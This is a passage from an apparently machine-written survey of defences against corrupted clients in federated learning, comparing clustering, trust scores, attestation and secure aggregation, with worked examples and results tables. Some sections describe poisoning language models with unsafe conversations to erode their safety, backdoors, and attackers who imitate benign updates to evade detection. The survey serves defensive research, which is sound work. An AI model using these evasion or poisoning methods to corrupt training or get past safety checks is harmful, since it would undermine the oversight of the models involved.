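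Updates can contain signs of unsafe training even when their similarity fails to separate benign from corrupted clients. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trained a linear classifier on labelled updates from both kinds of client. The classifier uses one of the two LoRA matrices in each adapted part of the model's first layer and scales the result to length 1, so like cosine similarity it uses only direction. With three of ten clients corrupted, the version that classifies each client's final update detected every corrupted update on Llama 3.1 and wrongly flagged 2.5% to 7.5% of benign ones.

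A small calculation shows how both results can be true. Suppose that 4% of every update's squared length lies along one direction, with a component of $+0.2$ for benign clients and $-0.2$ for corrupted ones. This adds 0.04 to the cosine similarity of two benign clients and subtracts 0.04 from that of a benign and a corrupted client. Ordinary differences in topic or writing style could easily hide this gap of 0.08. A classifier that has learned to use this direction can tell the clients apart by whether the component is $+0.2$ or $-0.2$.

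Tao, Tian and colleagues also tested FLAME and two ways of using the classifier. In one of these, the shadow version, each client trains a second set of LoRA matrices from a fixed starting point, only for the classifier to inspect. The next table gives the percentage of safe answers when three of ten clients were corrupted and the benign clients held LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

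| Model and source of unsafe data | No attack | Plain averaging | FLAME | Classifier on final updates | Shadow version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, BeaverTails | 75.8 | 14.8 | 18.5 | 66.0 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1, generated text | 75.8 | 12.3 | 14.8 | 78.1 | 79.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, BeaverTails | 96.2 | 44.2 | 61.2 | 56.7 | 96.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, generated text | 96.7 | 31.4 | 69.2 | 73.3 | 96.4 |

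FLAME barely helped on Llama but recovered between a third and three fifths of the lost safety on Qwen, and on one Qwen test it did better than the classifier applied to final updates. Whether grouping by similarity works therefore depends on the model as well as on the corrupted data.

The classifier needs labelled examples of corruption. Tao, Tian and colleagues took these from the same data sets as the corrupted clients' data, though they used different samples, so a new kind of harmful text might be harder to recognise. The classifier also requires all clients to start from the same random LoRA values, transfers poorly to other base models and becomes less precise as training continues. The shadow version avoids that last problem but relies on the client to train the second set honestly. The tests don't cover a client that uses clean data for the part the server inspects.

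Some clients may also send harmful updates unintentionally. *FedDetox* (2026) deals with users who don't know that their devices contain toxic text, and removes that text on the device before training. These clients aren't coordinating, so the server can't rely on signs of coordination to identify them.

#### Other signatures and larger groups

Other recent defences look for better evidence than the angle between two whole updates. Li, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FedLNS*, argue that normal variation among benign clients can hide malicious changes when the server compares every parameter, so they compare only the parameters of the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a language model. The server compares these parameters with a record of the latest values from all clients it has seen, tests whether the current clients form one group or two, and keeps the group that deviates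 less.

Their corrupted clients trained on wrong words instead of the correct ones. With 200 clients, 40% of them corrupted, the method achieved lower perplexity than all six alternatives on three kinds of language model, with both i.i.d. and skewed data. The largest reduction was 18.6%. However, their threat model excludes clients that deliberately imitate benign values in the normalisation layers, so the results don't show how well the method would work against a client that knows the rule.

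*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) does include some imitation. Its corrupted clients keep their LoRA matrices close to the current shared model to avoid detection. The defence learns from relations among several updates at once, on the theory that a group can reveal an inconsistency that no single update shows. On two topic-classification datasets, it improved accuracy by only 1.21% over existing defences, but the model's uncertainty, measured by the entropy of its classifications, fell by 44%.

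Clients with a shared goal can be easier to find from such relations, as the backdoor attackers were in the *FedGraph* tests. Clients that merely train on unsafe conversations may not resemble each other in this way.

### How realistic the attackers are

Critics object that many of these tests assume too powerful an attacker. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) argues that poisoning research makes unrealistic assumptions about the share of compromised clients, the total number of clients and the type of system. Li and colleagues cite its estimate that an attacker might control about 0.01% of real clients, because breaking into many devices is expensive. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) adds that random selection keeps most compromised clients out of any given round, and that real attackers may be unable to enlarge their updates.

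Corrupted clients have little effect on the average when they are rare and the server limits the length of updates. If 0.01% of a very large population is corrupted and the server picks 1,000 clients at random, about 90% of rounds contain no corrupted client. In a round with one corrupted client, if its update has normal length and is at right angles to 999 identical benign updates, it turns the average by only 0.06°. Without the length limit, a single update 1,000 times as long would have as much effect as all the others together.

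The objection applies most strongly to the adaptive test on ClippedClustering. The attacker in that test takes part in every round and sees all the benign updates, which ordinary clients never do. In the runs that failed on skewed data, it also controls at least 15% of clients. The test is good for finding out what the rule can guarantee, but it probably overstates the risk to a large network of phones.

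It applies less well to the attack by Vo and colleagues, which needs no such knowledge and still harmed about 4% of clients when 0.1% were corrupted. That 0.1% is ten times the estimate for compromised devices, but an attacker doesn't have to break into devices. Li and colleagues also cite a reply by Cao and Gong, who argue that attackers can use simulators to add fake clients. The number of clients an attacker can control then depends on how easily they can register new ones, as with the sybils that FoolsGold was designed to stop.

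In a small federation, such as ten companies fine-tuning a language model together, one corrupted client is already 10% of the total, and a server that picks three clients per round will include it in 30% of rounds. The attack with unsafe text also requires no knowledge of the other participants. In tests by Tao, Tian and colleagues, two corrupted clients out of ten cut Llama 3.1's share of safe answers from 76% to 21% under plain averaging. They didn't test the attack with only one corrupted client.

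## Methods that add to cosine similarity

Several defences supplement or replace cosine similarity. Some use outside information, such as examples the server trusts or a record of how each client trained. Others measure the same updates in a different way. Measuring the updates differently can expose attacks that cosine similarity doesn't detect, but it can't resolve a disagreement like the one between the ten digit-labelling clients.

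### A trusted direction

FLTrust, which Cao, Fang, Liu and Gong introduced in 2020, gives the server a small clean data set. In every round the server trains on these data and obtains its own update, $g_0$. Each client's trust score is the cosine similarity of its update $g_i$ to $g_0$, with negative values set to zero. The server then gives all updates the length of $g_0$ and averages them with the scores as weights:

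$$s_i = \max\big(0, \cos(g_i, g_0)\big), \qquad g = \frac{1}{\sum_j s_j}\sum_i s_i\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i$$

If $g_0$ is $(1, 0)$, the updates $(3, 4)$ and $(30, 40)$ both score 0.6 and enter the average as $(0.6, 0.8)$, so a client gains nothing by enlarging its update. The update $(-5, 12)$ has a similarity of $-0.38$ and gets no weight.

FLTrust doesn't need a benign majority, because updates that point away from $g_0$ have no influence, however many clients send them. In *MUDGUARD*'s tests on MNIST, a version of FLTrust kept accuracy at about 97% when most clients were corrupted.

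However, the clean data have to represent all the benign clients. To illustrate this, the table gives each client's trust score for two choices of trusted data, using the earlier model of the last layer with the same assumptions.

| Client | Trusted data with all ten classes | Trusted data with class b only |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, class a only | 0.20 | 0 |
| Benign, class b only | 0.20 | 1 |
| Corrupted, class a labelled as b | 0 | 0.60 |
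| Corrupted, all ten classes with a and b swapped | 0.78 | 0 |

With balanced trusted data, FLTrust keeps both specialised benign clients and rejects the client that mislabels class a. But it gives the client that swaps two labels almost four times the weight of a benign client with a single class, because most of the swapping client's data are ordinary. If the trusted data contain only examples of class b, FLTrust excludes the benign client with class a and gives the mislabelling client a weight of 0.60.

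FLTrust also did worse in tests with skewed data. In *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) attacked it with a backdoor on CIFAR-10. The backdoor worked 1.7% of the time on i.i.d. data and 28.3% of the time when each client held a random half of the classes.

In *Byzantine-robust Decentralized Federated Learning via Dual-domain Clustering and Trust Bootstrapping*, Sun, Liu and colleagues adapted FLTrust to training without a server, with each client using its own model as the reference. That model resembles only the models of clients with similar data. Under label flipping, a network trained this way on MNIST reached 18% accuracy, compared with 26% for plain averaging and 95% without an attack. Data skew may not be the only cause of the low accuracy, because this version also compares whole models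 instead of updates, a weakness it shares with FLAME.

### Loss on trusted data

Kritharakis and colleagues also give the server trusted data but don't use angles. The server runs each client's model on the trusted examples, records the loss, and divides the losses into two groups with 2-means clustering. The clustering starts with one centre at the lowest loss and one at the highest, and assigns each loss to the nearer centre. With losses of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 2.2 and 2.6, the server would keep and average the first three models.

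Their tests used ten clients with i.i.d. data, five of which attacked from round 15 of 50 onwards. Figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, label flipping | CIFAR-10, sign flipping | MNIST, label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 31.8 | 1.9 | 36.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 65.1 | 65.5 | 49.8 |
| Loss-based clustering | 64.9 | 65.5 | 98.4 |

Multi-Krum did as well on CIFAR-10, but it had to be given the number of corrupted clients. Kritharakis and colleagues attribute its failure on MNIST to the label flippers' updates being more similar to each other than the benign clients' updates were. Loss-based clustering avoids this problem because it never compares clients' updates with each other.

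A short argument explains why one benign client can be enough. Suppose the server keeps only the model with the lowest trusted loss. That loss can't exceed the average trusted loss of the benign clients' models. If the trusted loss differs from the true loss by at most $\delta$ for any parameters, the true loss of the chosen model satisfies

$$f(x_{t+1}) \le \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i\ \text{benign}} f\big(x_{t+1}^{(i)}\big) + 2\delta,$$

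where $N_t$ is the number of benign clients. The corrupted models don't appear on the right-hand side. But the tested method averages a whole group of models, which this inequality doesn't cover. More trusted examples reduce $\delta$ only if they come from the right distribution.

Kritharakis and colleagues leave non-i.i.d. data to future work, and their method could fail badly on such data. A benign client with examples of only one class may return a model that predicts that class for almost everything. This model gets about nine in ten examples wrong on balanced trusted data, so its high loss may put it in the corrupted group. A backdoored model, however, can have a low loss on clean examples. The tests included no backdoors or coordinated attacks such as "A Little Is Enough".

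### Other measures of distance

In *MUDGUARD*, the server computes the adjusted cosine similarity between every two clients by subtracting the mean from each update before comparing them. It then treats each client's row of the similarity matrix as a vector and clusters these vectors with DBSCAN, using Euclidean distance.

Comparing rows can magnify small differences. Suppose there are $n$ clients, every two clients in the same group have a similarity of $s$, and every two clients in different groups have a similarity of $u$. The distances between rows are

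$$d_{same} = \sqrt2\,(1-s), \qquad d_{diff} = \sqrt{2(1-u)^2 + (n-2)(s-u)^2}.$$

For $n = 100$, $s = 0.4$ and $u = 0.2$, these distances are 0.85 and 2.28. The distance between groups grows with the number of clients because each additional client adds another comparison. *MUDGUARD*'s default threshold for calling two clients neighbours is 1, which would separate these groups. If $s$ were only 0.2, however, $d_{same}$ would be 1.13 and even clients in the same group would not be neighbours. In this simple case, clients in the same group are neighbours only if their similarity is above 0.29, which may not hold when benign data are strongly skewed.

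As in Sattler and colleagues' original method, each cluster gets its own model. The main tests had 100 clients, 60 of them corrupted. The researchers controlled the skew by dividing the clients into ten groups and sending each example to the group for its class with probability $q$, so that $q = 0.1$ is i.i.d. These are the results on MNIST:

| | $q = 0.5$ | $q = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, benign clients training alone | 97.7% | 70.9% |
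| Accuracy under label flipping | 97.4% | 70.5% |
| Backdoor success | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Success with unusual 7s labelled as 1s | 2.3% | 6.0% |

The attacks did little damage at either level, although strong skew alone lowered accuracy by 27 points. *MUDGUARD* also separated label flippers from benign clients much better than FLAME did, but the comparison is unfair because FLAME assumes that most clients are benign.

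In the researchers' tests, attackers that kept their backdoored updates close to benign ones had almost no success. The tests didn't include dormant clients, which train honestly before they attack.

Sun and colleagues compare reconstructed data as well as models. In their method, DFL-Dual, each benign client evaluates the neighbours that send it their models:

1. It measures the straight-line distance between every two models.
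2. For each model, it searches for artificial images that would produce a similar update. It then compares the sets of images by their Wasserstein distance, roughly the least movement that would turn one set into the other.
3. It combines the two distances and clusters the clients in two stages. At each stage it prefers the group whose models have the higher average cosine similarity to its own.

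The artificial images come entirely from the models, so they aren't independent evidence about any client's data. DFL-Dual uses the client's own model to choose between two groups. It therefore assumes, like the adapted version of FLTrust, that a benign client resembles the other benign clients more than the corrupted ones.

It worked much better than that version, with 97% accuracy on MNIST under label flipping. Three backdoor attacks each succeeded less than 5% of the time on all three image data sets. Sun and colleagues also removed one part of the method at a time. On MNIST, the "A Little Is Enough" attack succeeded 0.6% of the time against the full method and 95.8% without the image comparison. On CIFAR-10, removing either the image comparison or the comparison with the client's own model changed the success rates by less than one point. The extra parts therefore seem to matter mostly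 on simpler images.

### Rewarding closeness and penalising likeness

The majority rule trusts clients that resemble each other, and FoolsGold distrusts them. *ProDiGy* combines both ideas, using straight-line distances instead of angles. Let $N$ be the number of clients and $f$ the number of corrupted ones, which the server has to know. Each client gets two scores:

- The proximity score is high if the client's update is close to others. The server adds up the squared distances to the other updates, leaving out the $f-1$ nearest and the $f$ farthest, and takes the inverse.
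- The dissimilarity score is the spread of the client's update and its $f-1$ nearest neighbours, divided by the length of their mean.

The server multiplies the scores, discards the $f$ clients with the lowest products, and averages the rest, weighted by their products. Suppose 3 of 10 clients are corrupted and send identical updates. Each corrupted client's two nearest neighbours are the other two corrupted clients, so the spread is zero and all three get a score of zero, however close they are to the benign clients.

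The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 3 of 10 clients corrupted, a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 and ten local steps per round. The middle column shows the best result among the median, trimmed mean, geometric median, Krum and centred clipping, each applied after the server averages every update with its nearest neighbours.

| Attack | Plain averaging | Best of five other rules | ProDiGy |
|---|---|---|---|
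| None | 75.3 | 77.1 | 74.7 |
| A Little Is Enough | 14.5 | 23.7 | 66.1 |
| Inner product manipulation, ε up to 0.1 | 68.2 | 59.9 | 68.3 |
| Inner product manipulation, ε up to 100 | 10.0 | 69.5 | 68.1 |
| Label flipping | 58.8 | 61.8 | 62.7 |
| Sign flipping | 10.0 | 69.4 | 61.5 |

*ProDiGy* had by far the best worst-case result, mainly because of how well it did under the "A Little Is Enough" attack, in which all corrupted clients send the same update. On handwriting from real users, with 30 of 100 clients corrupted, its accuracy under this attack was 87.5%, compared with at most 22.4% for the other rules.

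Sign flippers are harder for *ProDiGy* to detect because each reverses a gradient from its own data, so their updates differ from each other and the dissimilarity score doesn't catch them. In one round on skewed data, a benign client was closer to a sign flipper than to another benign client. When clients also smoothed their gradients over time, sign flipping reduced *ProDiGy*'s accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 46.7%, while plain averaging reached 64.0%. The tests included no backdoor attacks.

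### A profile of benign behaviour

*GShield* learns what normal similarity looks like during some "safe rounds" at the start of training, when it assumes that no client attacks. In each of these rounds, the server divides the clients into two clusters by the cosine similarity of their last-layer gradients and keeps the dominant one. It averages the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the similarities in that cluster over the safe rounds. Afterwards it accepts a client with similarity score $c_i$ only if

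$$\frac{|c_i - \mu|}{\sigma} \le z.$$

For example, with $\mu = 0.6$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $z = 2$, the server would accept scores from 0.4 to 0.8 and reject clients that are either too similar or too different.

The paper describes the method as needing no clean auxiliary data, but the safe rounds serve the same purpose. An attacker who is active from the start can corrupt the profile. Even without such an attacker, the profile can become outdated, because the similarity of benign updates often falls during training. The paper lists continual updating of the profile as future work.

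In the tests, the server used half of 50 clients in each round, and the data had a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. The corrupted clients relabelled one class as another. With 25% of clients corrupted and five safe rounds, the share of the attacked class that the model still recognised was as follows:

| Data set | Krum | Trimmed mean | FLAME | GShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-Darknet2020 (network traffic) | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 76.8% |
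| Fashion-MNIST | 80.5% | 88.8% | 85.0% | 92.3% |
| EMNIST (handwritten digits) | 86.8% | 85.0% | 87.3% | 97.9% |

With 15 safe rounds, *GShield*'s figures fell to 62.3% on the network traffic and 88.4% on EMNIST, even though a longer safe period should give a better profile. This is possibly because the profile then averages rounds in which benign clients had different levels of similarity. On Fashion-MNIST, the lead over FLAME shrank to 0.3 points. The tests did not include backdoors, model replacement, or attackers that coordinate or adapt to the defence.

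### Robust averaging inside each cluster

If a corrupted client gets into a benign cluster, the server can still limit its influence by replacing the plain mean with a more robust statistic. Tao and colleagues use the median or trimmed mean of each parameter within every cluster. They form the clusters with IFCA, in which benign clients choose the model with the lowest loss, so the server doesn't compare updates to assign clusters. Corrupted clients can pick any cluster and send any update.

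The danger is greatest if all the corrupted clients join the smallest cluster. Let $\alpha$ be the corrupted share of all clients and $p$ the share in the smallest benign cluster. If the server drops a share $\beta$ of values at each end, the convergence theorem for the trimmed mean requires approximately

$$\frac{4\alpha}{p} \le \beta < \frac12,$$

so $\alpha$ must be less than an eighth of $p$. With $k$ benign clusters of equal size, this means $\alpha < 1/(8k+1)$, or 5.9% for two clusters and 1.2% for ten. A simple count would only require the corrupted clients to be a minority in the cluster they join, which is far less strict. The theorem also assumes strongly convex losses, which rules out ordinary neural networks, and starting models already close to the correct ones.

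In simulations with linear models, both robust averages generally had smaller errors than plain averaging within clusters. But Tao and colleagues trimmed only 5% of values at each end with 5% of clients corrupted, although the theorem would have required at least 42% even with two clusters. They also didn't test the worst case, in which all the attackers join one cluster. Instead, the simulated attackers chose the model with the lowest loss. With ten clusters, attackers who all joined one would have made up about a third of it, too many for 5% trimming to remove.

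### Checking how the client trained

The server can also ask for proof that the client ran the right program. In remote attestation, protected hardware on the client's device signs a record of what the device did. Sentinel, a system built by Zhang and colleagues, records the order of the program's steps and the use of important variables such as the training data, weights and gradients. Each report includes a new number from the server, so a client can't reuse an old report. The server averages an update only if the record matches the expected training process.

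Sentinel was tested against two attacks, one that redirected the program to a malicious optimiser and one that replaced the finished update. The backdoor never worked with Sentinel, on either i.i.d. or non-i.i.d. data, but it worked at least 97.8% of the time with Krum. This difference is partly due to the test's design, because the attacks made exactly the kind of change that Sentinel records. On small Raspberry Pi computers, attestation increased training time by 9% to 20% and memory use by less than 1%.

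Attestation doesn't depend on benign clients being alike, so it is especially useful with skewed data. Zhang and colleagues say that Sentinel also protects against poisoned data, and it can detect changes to a data set after loading. But attestation can't prove that labels are true, so a client whose data were mislabelled before loading would still run the expected program and pass. The system also assumes that the protected hardware is secure, and it doesn't fully defend against physical tampering, for example with a sensor.

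Attestation could therefore complement clustering by cosine similarity. It excludes clients that fabricate or reverse their updates. The corrupted clients that remain are those that flip labels, and the separation theorem can apply to them.

### When the server cannot see individual updates

Most of these methods require the server to inspect each client's update, which is a privacy risk. *MUDGUARD* cites work that reconstructed training images from gradients, down to individual pixels. Secure aggregation reduces this risk by showing the server only the sum of the updates. If one client sends $3 + r$ and another sends $5 - r$, where $r$ is a random number that the server doesn't know, the server can compute the sum, 8, but can't recover the 3 or the 5. It therefore can't compute the cosine similarity of the two clients' updates.

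As a simple compromise, Sattler and colleagues proposed in 2019 that all clients transform their updates in the same way, kept secret from the server, that preserves lengths and angles, such as by shuffling the parameters. Swapping the entries of $(3, 4)$ and $(5, -12)$ gives $(4, 3)$ and $(-12, 5)$, and the inner product is still $-33$. The server clusters and averages the shuffled updates, and the clients then reverse the shuffle. But every client knows the order, so one that colludes with the server can reveal everyone's updates. The method also doesn't work with FLTrust as it stands, because the server would need the secret order to compare its own update with the clients'.

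*EBS-CFL* adapts FLTrust's scoring so that it works on encoded updates. A separate key centre gives each client its own secret matrices. If the server tries to decode a single client's update, it gets the update plus a random mask, but the masks cancel when it adds all the updates. To set negative similarities to zero without seeing them, the server uses the identity

$$\max(0, x) = \frac{x + \sqrt{x^2}}{2},$$

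which it can evaluate on encoded numbers. It can also check that each client has scaled its update to length 1. The scheme hides which cluster a client belongs to as well, and the cost to each client need not grow with the number of clients. In return, the server needs clean data and a preset number of clusters, and the key centre must not share the clients' keys with it.

*MUDGUARD* avoids trusted data by splitting each update among several servers, a minority of which may be malicious. To reduce the overhead, it keeps only the sign of each parameter's change. If $h$ of $d$ signs differ between two clients, their cosine similarity is $1 - 2h/d$, so the servers only need to count differing signs. For the network trained on CIFAR-10, a round still took 48 seconds and 5,909 MB of communication, compared with 24 seconds and 758 MB for ordinary federated learning. Discarding the sizes of the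 changes also made clustering less accurate.

Clustering can weaken privacy even when the encryption works. If a single benign client is grouped with corrupted ones, the corrupted clients can subtract their own updates from the cluster's total and recover the benign client's update. *MUDGUARD* has clients add random noise to their gradients for this reason.

### What each method assumes

| Method | What it adds | Main assumption |
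|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | An update from clean data at the server | The clean data represent all benign clients |
| Loss-based clustering by Kritharakis and colleagues | Each model's loss on clean data | Benign models do well on the clean data and corrupted ones do badly |
| *MUDGUARD* | Each client's similarities to all others | Benign clients are similar enough to group, and corrupted clients remain distinct |
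| DFL-Dual | Distances between models and between reconstructed images | A benign client's own model is a good guide to who else is benign |
| *ProDiGy* | A penalty for updates that are too alike | The server knows the number of corrupted clients |
| *GShield* | A profile of similarity from the first rounds | Those rounds contain no attack, and normal similarity stays stable |
| Robust averaging by Tao and colleagues | A median or trimmed mean in each cluster | The number of clusters is known, and few clients are corrupted relative to the smallest one |
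| Sentinel | A signed record of the client's training | The hardware is secure and the data were correct before training |
| *EBS-CFL* | Trust scores on encoded updates | The server has clean data, and the key centre keeps the clients' keys from it |
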